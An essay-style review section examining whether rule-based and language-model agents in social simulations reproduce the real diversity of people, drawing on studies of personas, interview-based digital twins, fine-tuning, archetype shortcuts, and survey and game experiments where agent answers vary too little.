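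This was a real achievement for an agent-based model. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) later added housing markets, and Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) applied the approach to Italy in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*. But the tests concern totals, and a formula that doesn't model individuals forecast GDP just as well, so accurate forecasts are no evidence that the 8.9 million agents resemble individual Austrians.

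In some ways, the model's agents do not differ from one another. Every household spends the same 94% of its income on consumption, whether it lives off dividends or unemployment benefit. All agents learn, but they form their expectations of growth and inflation in the same way. They also pay the same average rate of income tax, although Austria's real rates rise with income. Matching the model to a census sets how many people of each kind it contains, but how differently they behave still depends on the rules.

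### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is therefore false as a general statement. Rule-based agents can differ as much as the modeller likes, and for a habit that a platform records, such as how often people post, one number per user can reproduce the real distribution almost exactly. The premise is true of models in which all agents share one rule and one set of parameters. It is also partly fair as a criticism of common practice, since Sittar and colleagues report that most agent-based models still rely on rules without a basis in data. Such rules can make agents differ, but there is little reason to expect the agents to differ as real users do.

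The premise is still true in a weaker form, since rule-based agents differ only in the ways that a modeller thought of and could measure. For example, Murdock and colleagues' data-driven model varies how much users post, but apart from a few agents with fixed views, everyone's trust shifts by the same 5% per post, so no other agent is unusually gullible or stubborn. An agent also couldn't ignore politics but repost everything about the local football club unless the modeller added topics and a taste for each. Gao and colleagues are right that no set of rules will cover every way in which people differ.

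*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) makes the related criticism that hand-crafted rules capture aggregate patterns but poorly reproduce the nuanced, context-dependent behaviour of real individuals. This concerns how accurately the rules represent each person, not how much simulated users can differ from one another.

### Parameters that the data cannot pin down

A modeller who does think of a difference may be unable to measure it. Statisticians call a parameter identified if different values of it would lead to different observations. When Eva and Finn first met, both had a bound of 0.15 and neither moved, which would have happened for any value of *μ*. When the bound was 0.3 they met at 0.5, so we can work out *μ*, but the bound could be anything above 0.2. Observing many meetings, with their opinions at different distances apart, would determine both numbers. Researchers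 can rarely do this. Zhong, Japkowicz and colleagues (2025), in *A parameter-free model for the online spread of far-right messages*, note that data following individuals' opinions over time are scarce, often because the subject is sensitive.

Modellers therefore tend to adjust such parameters until the simulated totals look right. As Zhong and colleagues point out, this leaves the individual values unknown. Lorenz's simulations show that if a poll finds nearly everyone has come to agree, everyone might have a bound of 0.3, or half might have a bound of 0.11 and the other half 0.22. A campaign message 0.25 away from the consensus would be within range of everyone in the first population and no one in the second.

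The problem gets worse as agents become more individual. Giving 1,000 agents their own *ε* and *μ* creates 2,000 unknowns, which a few curves of average opinion cannot determine. Economists have long similarly objected that agent-based models have so many free parameters that they can reproduce almost any pattern. Poledna and colleagues respond by taking most parameters from official accounts and testing the model on data not used to fit it. That works for tax rates and the sizes of industries, which statistical offices measure, but no office publishes people's confidence bounds.

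Zhong and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using a language model to update opinions. Their 150 agents read real far-right posts, and GPT generates each reader's new opinion on a scale from −10 to 10, given the reader's age, sex, race and education. No parameter sets how easily people change their minds, which is why the paper's title includes "parameter-free". However, the program rejects any answer more than two points from the agent's current opinion and queries GPT again. This limit is reasonable, since one post seldom changes anyone's mind by much, but it is still a parameter, and it is the same for every agent.

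### Agents without words

Rule-based agents also produce no language. A post in Murdock and colleagues' model is a numbered piece of information with a level of trust attached. The model can estimate what happens if moderators remove false claims more quickly, but not whether a correction would work better if it were funny. Zhong and colleagues raise the same objection to models of extremism, which cannot estimate the effect of a campaign to debunk a specific argument. Rule-based users therefore cannot differ in how they write or how they respond to particular wording. Studying questions that depend on wording requires either a language model or data on how people reacted to similar texts.

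### Leaving things out on purpose

Modellers reply that they leave out detail deliberately. Lorenz left out individual values of *μ* to avoid complicating the model further, and studied only two bounds because two already made its behaviour much more complex. If all 1,000 agents had differed in a dozen ways, he would have struggled to show why the closed-minded agents in the centre mattered. Zhong and colleagues want to add text, but they grant that a model is a simplification and that models without text have answered important questions. There is a stronger argument that abstraction is a virtue, but even this modest one explains why many modellers see uniform agents as a choice and not a failure.

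How well the reply holds up depends on the research question. Lorenz's own result shows that leaving out a difference for simplicity can reverse the answer. Poledna and colleagues ignored Austria's progressive tax rates to keep their model simple, and it forecast GDP about as well as competing models. The same simplification would ruin a study of which households a tax rise would hurt most.

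## How a language-model agent is given an individual character

A modeller can make one rule-based agent unusual by changing a number. A language model holds no number for any particular user, so the modeller has to supply a character as text or through further training.

Suppose Gina is a simulated nurse on X. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that would assemble a prompt for her decision each time her turn came. The prompt includes a persona that describes her, a memory and a feed. The memory lists posts she has already seen, with their likes and comments, and her own earlier actions and the reasons for them. The feed holds new posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers whose posts match her interests. The prompt also lists the 21 actions open to her, including reposting, muting someone and doing nothing.

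The language model then gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete (Barolo, *From Tokens to Agents*, 2026). Agents in OASIS give a reason as well as an action, and if the reason comes first, one unlikely word in it can change the action. The reply follows a fixed format so that the program can read it. In *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset for training such agents, like, follow, repost and ignore are each marked "true" or "false". If repost is marked "true", the program can pass the message on to Gina's followers.

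Suppose the model's reply can be one of three options, and the model gives a probability of 80% to ignoring a message, 15% to liking it and 5% to reposting it. Before the program draws one option at random, it can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, *τ*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Temperature | Ignore | Like | Repost |
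|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 15% |

A higher temperature makes Gina less predictable, but a thousand copies of her would still have the same chance of each action. Temperature also changes how often every user reposts. At zero, the program always picks the most likely option, so Gina never reposts, and neither does a user with a 40% chance of reposting and a 60% chance of ignoring. A very low temperature can therefore erase a difference in behavior that the personas created.

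All agents on one base model share the function that produces these odds:

P(action) = *F*(personaᵢ, memoryᵢ, feedᵢ; *w*)

The weights *w*, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training, have no subscript *i* because all the agents share them. To give agents different dispositions, a researcher has to give them different personas or different weights.

The modeller can also make users differ through classical parameters outside the language model. In OASIS, each user has 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, which determine when the program prompts the model for a decision. Yang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from real users' past activity. When they set every probability to 1, the simulation reproduced the spread of real posts less accurately.

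### Labels and invented lives

The easiest persona to build is a list of demographic labels, which requires only census or survey tables. Such tables rarely exist for social media users, so *SocioVerse* inferred 15 labels, including income, religion and personality, from what people had posted. Language models labelled some of the users, human annotators corrected the labels, and classifiers trained on the corrected data labelled the rest. The pool has about 30 posts per user from X but fewer than five per user from the Chinese platform Rednote, which is little evidence for inferring a trait such as religion.

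Even accurate labels leave out most of a person. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out that a few traits fit many people. If a prompt describes Gina only as a 40-year-old nurse from Texas, the model may make her a churchgoer in one run and an atheist in the next. Kang and colleagues don't regard this as an error, since both women could exist. To keep Gina the same person, the modeller has to add each new trait to her prompt. Li and Tao warn that models also fill the gaps with stereotypes, and that rewording or reordering a persona can change how the agent behaves.

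A generated life story supplies more detail without requiring data on any individual. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) has a language model write many life stories in response to the open request "Tell me about yourself". The researchers then ask each story's narrator demographic questions, because a story may not mention age or income. They select a set of narrators that matches the target population, then ask the survey questions. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaced the single request with a longer interview and used a language model to review the answers. *Anamnesis* (2026) offers the method as a platform with a ready-made collection of stories.

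A long story keeps Gina's answers fairly consistent, but there is no real Gina to compare her with. The matching step guarantees only that the population has the right demographics. If the language model tends to write about resilient people who overcame hardship, the population will have the right ages and incomes but too many resilient people.

### Posts and interviews

An agent that stands for a particular person needs evidence from that person. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* compared two ways of using a real user's past replies. The researchers gave three small models either up to 29 of the replies, each with the post it answered, or a short biography that a larger model had condensed from them. The models predicted the user's next reply better from the past replies than from the biography. After fine-tuning, adding the biography to the replies did not improve the predictions,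 as expected, because the biography came from the same replies and could only lose information.

Past posts show what a user talks about and how, but not how often the user stays silent. The study left out anyone with fewer than four replies, and its models always had a reply to predict. *PsyMemBehav* (2026) uses far richer records, about 950 actions for each of 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. For each decision, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories and adds them to a profile with 41 descriptors. These records also omit the messages a user scrolled past without acting, so they can't be used to estimate how readily that user reposts.

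Interviews can reach people who rarely post. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The current version of the study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model never saw the answer it had to predict.

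| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic labels did little better than predicting the same answer for everyone. The interview and an ordinary questionnaire both helped a great deal. Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographics and survey answers, about the same as the language model's best result. But the trees had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, while the language model can attempt a question nobody has answered.

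More detailed information about each person did not help agents predict choices in the economic games. The average error was 0.27 with demographic labels and 0.29 with interview and survey combined, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games. The two-hour interviews thus revealed much about people's attitudes but little about what they would do with money. Interviews may not reveal what people will repost either.

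### What "learned from people" can mean

Researchers may mean any of three things when they say an agent has learned from people. In pre-training, a model learns to continue general text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning on a population trains the model further on records of how a group of people answered or acted. Fitting to one person adjusts the agent using that person's record. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), most simulations leave the model's weights unchanged and put everything else in the prompt, partly because suitable data for fine-tuning are scarce.

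Fine-tuning can teach a model habits that are hard to describe in words. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites SOCRATES, a model trained on individual responses from experiments. In new studies, its predicted distributions of answers were 26% closer to the human distributions than its base model's were. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) found that training on social media data brought models closer to human opinions on average, but did not improve one that already performed well.

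The gains from fine-tuning depend on what the model knew before. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* fine-tuned each model on 3,800 users per language. In English, the predicted replies became closer in meaning to the real ones. In German this similarity barely changed, and in Luxembourgish it fell, although the length of the replies became more realistic. The models had learned how Luxembourgish commenters write without getting better at predicting their opinions.

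Fine-tuning on a population also changes *w* for everyone at once, so differences between users still have to come from the prompt. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants and tested it on others. With interviews and surveys in the prompt, it answered 75.2% of the questions correctly, up from 69.0% before training. A version given only demographic labels in training and testing reached 62.2%.

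Fitting the weights to one person would require a separate set of weights for each user. A method called LoRA makes this technically possible by storing what a model learns in a small add-on that a program can swap in and out. But a few dozen posts from one user are little to train on. *BluePrint* instead groups similar users and trains on each group's posts, so it represents types of users, as classical models do. The studies of posts and interviews above fit the model to each person entirely through the prompt.

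Agents can also be given different weights by running them on different base models, which requires no human data. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, simulated people running on two base models played a game in which they could send money to a stranger and hope for a return. The average amount sent depended on the base model, though richer and better-educated personas sent more on both. Mixing models would thus add variety in trust, but Gina's traits give no basis for choosing which model should play her.

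### Many authors, one assistant

A model fresh from pre-training has seen text by a huge number of authors. Kang and colleagues treat it as a mixture of possible speakers:

P(reply | conversation) = sum over speakers of P(speaker | conversation) × P(reply | speaker, conversation)

If a conversation could equally well involve a bored teenager or an angry pensioner, half of the replies should sound like each.

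Companies then train the model to be a helpful assistant, using examples of good responses and human ratings. This makes the kinds of response that raters prefer more likely. Suppose half of all people would answer a sad post with sympathy, 30% with a joke and 20% with an insult. If raters prefer sympathy, training pushes the probability of a sympathetic response towards 100%. That is useful in an assistant, but a simulation would then miss the half of people who would joke or insult. Giving the model a persona may bring back the jokes, but the persona has to counteract the training.

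Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after such training. They used MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are indistinguishable. On Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot conversations, the larger pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against human replies, and their assistant versions scored substantially lower. The assistant versions also repeated their instructions in conversation. In a travel-planning task, one simulated customer had private wishes that included outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker asked how they were, a human and a pretrained model said they were fine, while the assistant version immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

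Pretrained models did not always do better. In dialogues about bookings, one assistant version matched the mix of human requests and answers more closely than its pretrained original did. Pretrained models' replies also sometimes go off topic or stop reflecting what the speaker wants. Kang and colleagues therefore propose having a pretrained model write several replies and an assistant pick one without editing it, which kept nearly all the variety.

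These results come from models with at most 24 billion parameters, and the assistants were told only to act as "a user", so a newer model with a detailed persona may reproduce more of the variation among humans. Varied replies also do not guarantee distinct users, because a pretrained model may write as a teenager now and as a pensioner an hour later unless the prompt contains enough text to establish one speaker.

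### One answer for thousands of agents

Giving every agent its own prompt takes a lot of computing time. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, simulated 10 million people reacting to eight rounds of news about a subway attack. With one model call per person per round, this took 80 million calls and nine and a half days.

Chopra and colleagues avoid most such calls by grouping residents into archetypes. Their prompt lists a New Yorker's sex, age, area and monthly income, the number of new COVID-19 cases nearby and the change since the previous month, the length of the pandemic so far, and any stimulus payment. It ends with a yes-or-no question, either whether this person isolates at home or whether they go to work. The program asks GPT-3.5 each question several times for each combination of details, then uses the share of yes answers as the probability *p* for every resident who fits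 that combination.

If two of three answers are yes, about two thirds of the group go to work that week. A fresh draw decides who goes the next week, so the between-user variance within an archetype is zero. Three answers also limit *p* to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and if all three agree, the whole group does the same thing.

About 400 queries covered one weekly decision by all 8.4 million residents, or one query for every 21,000 people. Chopra and colleagues checked the simulated changes in the share of people working or seeking work against official figures for December 2020 to March 2021. The match improved as they added case numbers and then stimulus payments to the prompt, but the correlation was positive in only three of the five boroughs. The match also improved when they queried GPT-3.5 more times per archetype, or used the stronger GPT-4o with few queries per archetype.

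They then compared three kinds of agent, allowing at most 300 queries per step. They calibrated each simulation to past data and used it to forecast 16 weeks of infections and 80 weeks of unemployment. The table shows the mean squared errors of these forecasts.

| Agents | Number simulated | Unemployment | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Rule-based | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
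| One query each | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Archetypes clearly gave the best forecasts, but not because they were more individual. The rule-based agents followed a standard infection equation and could not decide to isolate. Letting agents stay at home as cases rise evidently improves the forecasts, and a modeller could write a rule for that too. The agents that each had their own query were the most individual and gave the worst forecasts, but there were only 300 of them, each representing 28,000 residents, which is too few for a realistic epidemic. Nobody ran individual queries for the whole city, so the comparison cannot show what was lost by using archetypes. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that archetypes may miss differences between individuals.

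The archetypes did let the researchers experiment with behaviour. When they added 30 weeks to the stated length of the pandemic, agents isolated less and the simulated outbreak grew. Making the Delta variant as contagious as Omicron also raised Delta's peak, but it stayed below the peak of the later Omicron wave, when people were more tired of restrictions.

OASIS makes fewer model calls by leaving most agents inactive. In its largest experiment, with a million ordinary users and 196 prominent ones, an ordinary user had a 1% chance of activation. If that chance applies at each of the 60 steps, ordinary users are activated about 600,000 times instead of 60 million, and 55% of them never act. Even with a small open model, Llama 3 8B, the experiment needed 24 high-end processors for up to a week. Yang and colleagues generated the ordinary users' profiles by drawing age, personality and profession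 independently, so the combinations may not resemble those in any real population.

Other platforms replace the language model for most decisions. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* trains a small neural network to imitate the language model's answers. It draws its billion agents from 10,000 survey profiles, an average of 100,000 agents per profile. Hybrid populations also reduce language-model use. *GASim* (2026) used a language model for 100 of its 10,000 agents and consumed 61,771 tokens, while using one for every agent would have consumed 24.3 million.

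Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce the number of model calls while still representing unusual people individually. Their program queries the model for selected prototype agents and estimates the other agents' answers from the most similar prototypes. It always queries the agents with the most unusual profiles directly, and spot-checks others to correct the totals. This reduced the number of calls from 80 million to about 210,000. The final distribution of opinions was fairly close to that of the full simulation, in which the model answered for each agent separately, but only 54% of the agents gave the same answer in both.

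## Whether language-model agents vary as people do in surveys and experiments

Surveys and laboratory experiments test premise 2 most directly, because researchers can ask an agent and the person it represents the same question and compare their answers. They can then check separately whether the agents' answers have the same average and spread as people's answers, and whether each agent gives the same answer as the person it represents.

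Agents that make the best possible guess about each individual will vary too little, unless they know nearly everything that matters about each one. Suppose 60% of nurses in Texas support some policy, and each agent simulates one of them, knowing only the nurse's job and state. If every agent gives the likelier answer, 60% of them match their nurse, but the agents all agree. If each agent instead says yes with a probability of 60%, the agents reproduce the average and the spread, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% match their nurse.

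### Respondents made from demographic profiles

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), an early case for simulated respondents, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of thousands of real survey respondents. According to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, GPT-3's answers closely reproduced the links between background, attitudes and voting in several groups, a property that Argyle and colleagues called "algorithmic fidelity". But they did not systematically check whether the answers varied enough within each group.

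According to the same review, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The averages were fairly close, but the simulated answers varied substantially less. The researchers also fitted regressions, equations that estimate how an opinion changes with one trait, such as age, while the others stay the same. The simulated answers often led to different estimates, and sometimes to the opposite conclusion. A campaign that relied on them might estimate overall support for a policy correctly but target the wrong voters. The same prompt also produced different distributions of answers at different times, which makes such results hard to reproduce.

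Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson make a related complaint in the title of their 2025 paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Misportraying a group means getting its views wrong, and flattening it means making its members too alike. The unanimous nurses are flattened but not misportrayed, since most real nurses do support the policy.

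In 2026, the Pew Research Center tested digital twins, which are agents built from data about particular people, and found signs of both errors. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that they also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

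### What 85% accuracy means

The strongest evidence in favour comes from the interview study by Park and colleagues. It is best known for a figure from its first version, in 2024. The interview agents reached 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, compared with about 70% for agents that had only demographic labels, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. Neither figure is the share of answers that the agents got right. People do not always repeat their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

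normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent gets right ÷ share the person repeats

If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the agent gets 68% right, the normalised accuracy is 85%.

The division makes sense, because an agent can hardly be expected to predict answers that the person would not give again. But it also makes weak predictions look good. The next table applies the division to the results of the current version, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The last column places each method on a scale from 0% (predicting the most common answer for everybody) to 100% (matching people's own consistency).

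| Basis of the prediction | Normalised accuracy | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic labels | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 100% | 100% |

A population of identical agents, built without information about the individual, would score 75%. The interview agents scored 87%, which is a large gain, though only about halfway to the score from predicting each person's answers with their own earlier answers.

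The gain seems to come more from facts in the interviews than from how people talk. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, the share of correct answers fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript reduced it to 67.1%. Participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and gave the model some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work.

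Richer information also made the agents' answers more varied. Their standard deviation was 70% of the human figure for agents with demographic labels and 87% for agents with interviews and survey answers. The typical error in the average answer fell from 0.31 to 0.16 of a standard deviation. However, an agent's answer to one question still predicted its answers to others too well. The average strength of the correlation between two answers was 0.36 with labels and 0.21 with the richer information, compared with 0.12 among people.

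Too little spread also distorts experiments. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. If a message raises support by one point among both people and agents, but the standard deviation is 2 for people and 1 for agents, the effect is 0.5 for people and 1.0 for agents. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the effects among the best-informed agents ranked almost the same as those among people (a correlation of 0.92) but were typically 4.9 times as large, partly because the agents' answers varied too little. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the expected effect, so someone who planned a study from these agents could recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

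Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected the data. The interviews are not public, so outside teams cannot rebuild the agents.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Researchers can build agents from a public dataset instead. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a survey in which 2,058 Americans each spent about 2.4 hours answering 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. In a first test, digital twins built from the answers reached a normalised accuracy of 88%, but the researchers did not compare them with agents that had only demographic labels.

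Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They recruited 1,784 of the same people for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered for each person, using the person's earlier answers as its persona. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so answering 6 for someone who chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

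| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic labels | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than twins given 14 demographic labels, but their correlation, which measures how well the twins rank people, was higher. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic labels might both answer 3, which is one point off for each person. Fuller twins might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off for each but puts the two people in the right order. Even the improved correlation of 0.20 is weak, because it means that the twins' answers account for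 only about 4% of the variance among people.

The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 of a standard deviation, about the error you would expect from surveying only ten people. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave without any persona than to those of the people they represented.

Some errors had a consistent direction. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to answer correctly whether or not their counterparts knew the answer. Besides being too alike, the twins were less accurate for participants with less education, lower incomes or less moderate politics.

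Park and colleagues later applied some of the same checks to their own agents. With demographic labels, Claude Opus 5.5's answers matched the person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time, much as in Peng and colleagues' study. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the person's 73% of the time and that simulation's 64%. These agents' answers also matched the person's slightly more often than they matched a demographic stereotype. The gap in accuracy between political groups shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, which is about the size of the difference in the groups' own consistency.

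The newer model may explain part of this contrast, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their variations raised the correlation above 0.23. The difference in questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and the other survey questions also covered. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms and online advertising from personality tests and reasoning puzzles. People's attitudes in one area are a poor guide to their attitudes in another, so the twins had little relevant information to work from.

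Older questions may also appear in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment on defaults, which tests whether people stick with a preselected option, but no effect in a newly designed one. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar pattern in polls. Their twins came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The three work with Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in human respondents, but the pattern agrees with the default experiments.

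### The "average persona"

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* calls the typical failure an "average persona" and analyses it by mean and variance. In the milder case, the agents' mean behaviour is right but they vary too little. For example, in a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. Researchers can still use such agents to study broad patterns, but not to estimate exact proportions or explain one agent's decisions. In the more serious case, the mean is also wrong, and researchers may learn little about the population from the simulation. Of the nine reviewed studies that checked variance, seven found too little.

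The paper blames training, arguing that a model which learns to predict text is rewarded for common views and neglects rare ones. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 70% of writers would answer yes to some question. If the model assigns yes a probability *p*, its average penalty in pre-training is

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when *p* is 0.7, and more than doubles, to 1.39, when *p* is 0.99. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for giving the minority view its proper share. Much of the loss of variation may instead come from later training as an assistant, as in the dialogues that Kang and colleagues compared. People who rarely write online will be underrepresented either way.

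Asking each agent for its best guess narrows the spread of answers further, as with the Texan nurses. Sampling answers at random from the model's probabilities would help only if those probabilities were accurate.

More capable models do not necessarily vary more. When given demographic labels, the older GPT-4o lost little of the human spread in Park and colleagues' survey, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30%. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models through 30 tests from 15 human studies. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models did not reliably score higher.

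For the 11 tests of behaviour, a simulation scores 50 if the experimenters' change has no effect, and scores higher the larger the effect is in the right direction. If 70% of agents reveal private information on a casual website and 50% do on a formal one, the score is 54. Li and colleagues obtained some scores above 95 by prompting agents to reason imperfectly and weigh privacy against benefits. By their formula, such a score requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other. The agents therefore reacted in the right direction, but possibly far more strongly than people do.

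### Laboratory games and the missing extremes

Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the largest estimate of missing variety in *From Blueprint to Reality*, a study of social capital (the networks, trust and norms that help groups cooperate). They asked 20 older adults whether they would use a digital care service in eight scenarios, which varied how well neighbours knew each other, who recommended the service and whether neighbours usually helped one another. Twenty agents running on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, answered the same questions. Across the scenarios, the share of willing agents correlated with the share of willing people at 0.974. But Ling and colleagues also write that the agents' responses had only one-twentieth of the variability found in real populations.

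The researchers do not define that measure. It cannot be the ordinary variance of the yes-or-no answers, because that depends only on the share who say yes, and the agents' share matched the people's. If 60% of people say yes, the variance is 0.24, and the agents' variance could be a twentieth of that only if about 99% of them gave the same answer. Perhaps the figure describes how much answers varied when the researchers repeated the questions. Either way, it is weak evidence about differences between people. The comparisons of social groups are also fragile because the groups are small. More trust persuaded one of the six poorest agents and two of the six poorest people.

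*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports an even wider range, with responses 20 to 300 times less variable than people's, although the main experimental effects closely tracked the human ones (a correlation of 0.915). The surveys above found a much smaller gap in variability. Park and colleagues' demographic agents had 70% of the human standard deviation, or about half the human variance. The loss of variety therefore depends heavily on the task, the model and the persona, and no single figure, such as one-twentieth, applies to language-model agents in general.

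*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly which human behaviour the agents fail to reproduce. The agents played the beer distribution game, in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer each order stock from the next company up the chain. Small changes in demand tend to cause larger and larger swings in orders along the chain, and the agents reproduced this. The researchers then compared how much the agents' orders varied over time with the results of two human studies.

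| Players | Median variance of orders | Mean variance of orders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 agents | 18.7 | 39 |
| People, first study | 20.5 | 8,434 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 23.1 | 58 |
| People, second study | 30.9 | 1,148 |

The medians are similar, so the agents resembled typical players. But the human means are far higher because a few people's orders swung wildly, and none of the agents' did. A company that used the agents to estimate its risk of a severe shortage would probably underestimate it. The missing extremes also made one remedy, letting players see the stock held along the chain, look more dependable. With it, orders became significantly steadier in all four groups of agents that Jiang and colleagues tested, but in only one of the two human studies by the same statistical test.

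Richer personas did not improve accuracy in Park and colleagues' economic games, and none of the prompted agents predicted people's choices clearly better than giving everyone the average choice. Adding interviews and survey answers to the persona lowered the correlation with people's choices from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.50. The agents stayed too close to the choice that would earn the most money, however much information they were given about the person.

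The agents' average behavior sometimes differs from people's too, and in different directions for different models. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* contrasts two studies of repeated games in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. In one, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave betrayals and cooperated far more than people do. In the other, the agents could refuse ever to cooperate again after being betrayed.

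### What training on human answers recovers

Fine-tuning on human answers can correct some of these errors. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on other participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. It removed a median of 69% of the distortion found in Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic labels, across eight measures that included errors in averages, spread and the links between opinions. Claude with interviews and survey answers but no fine-tuning removed 54%. Fine-tuning on demographic labels alone removed 28%, so most of the benefit depended on detailed information about each person.

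In the economic games, the trained model had an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.29 for Claude with the same information. But it achieved this by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone. Training also replaced the excessive focus on earnings with excessive generosity. Researchers who looked only at the average error would have concluded that the agents represented individuals better.

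The kind of training data matters as well. Peng and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twins' survey data, and Centaur, a model fine-tuned to predict human behaviour. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did no better than the ordinary version, and Centaur did worse. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained two small models on forum posts and dialogues labelled by personality type. Three language models judged the trained models no better than the originals at portraying the types, though the judges often disagreed. A label such as "introvert" on a forum post gives a model much less to learn from than a person's answers to hundreds of questions.

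Researchers who need only the distribution of answers in a group may not need individual records or fine-tuning. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* presents a small specialised model that learned from surveys without interviews or individual records. Its error on one set of held-out questions was 0.045, so 4.5% of simulated respondents would have to change their answer to match the real distribution. A statistical model based on demographics had an error of 0.051, and using the national figure for every group gave 0.056. On another set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 0.033 after seeing only a few examples, compared with 0.047 for the specialised model. These results are good for groups, but they are not evidence that any agent matches a particular person.

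## Whether language-model agents act and write like real social media users
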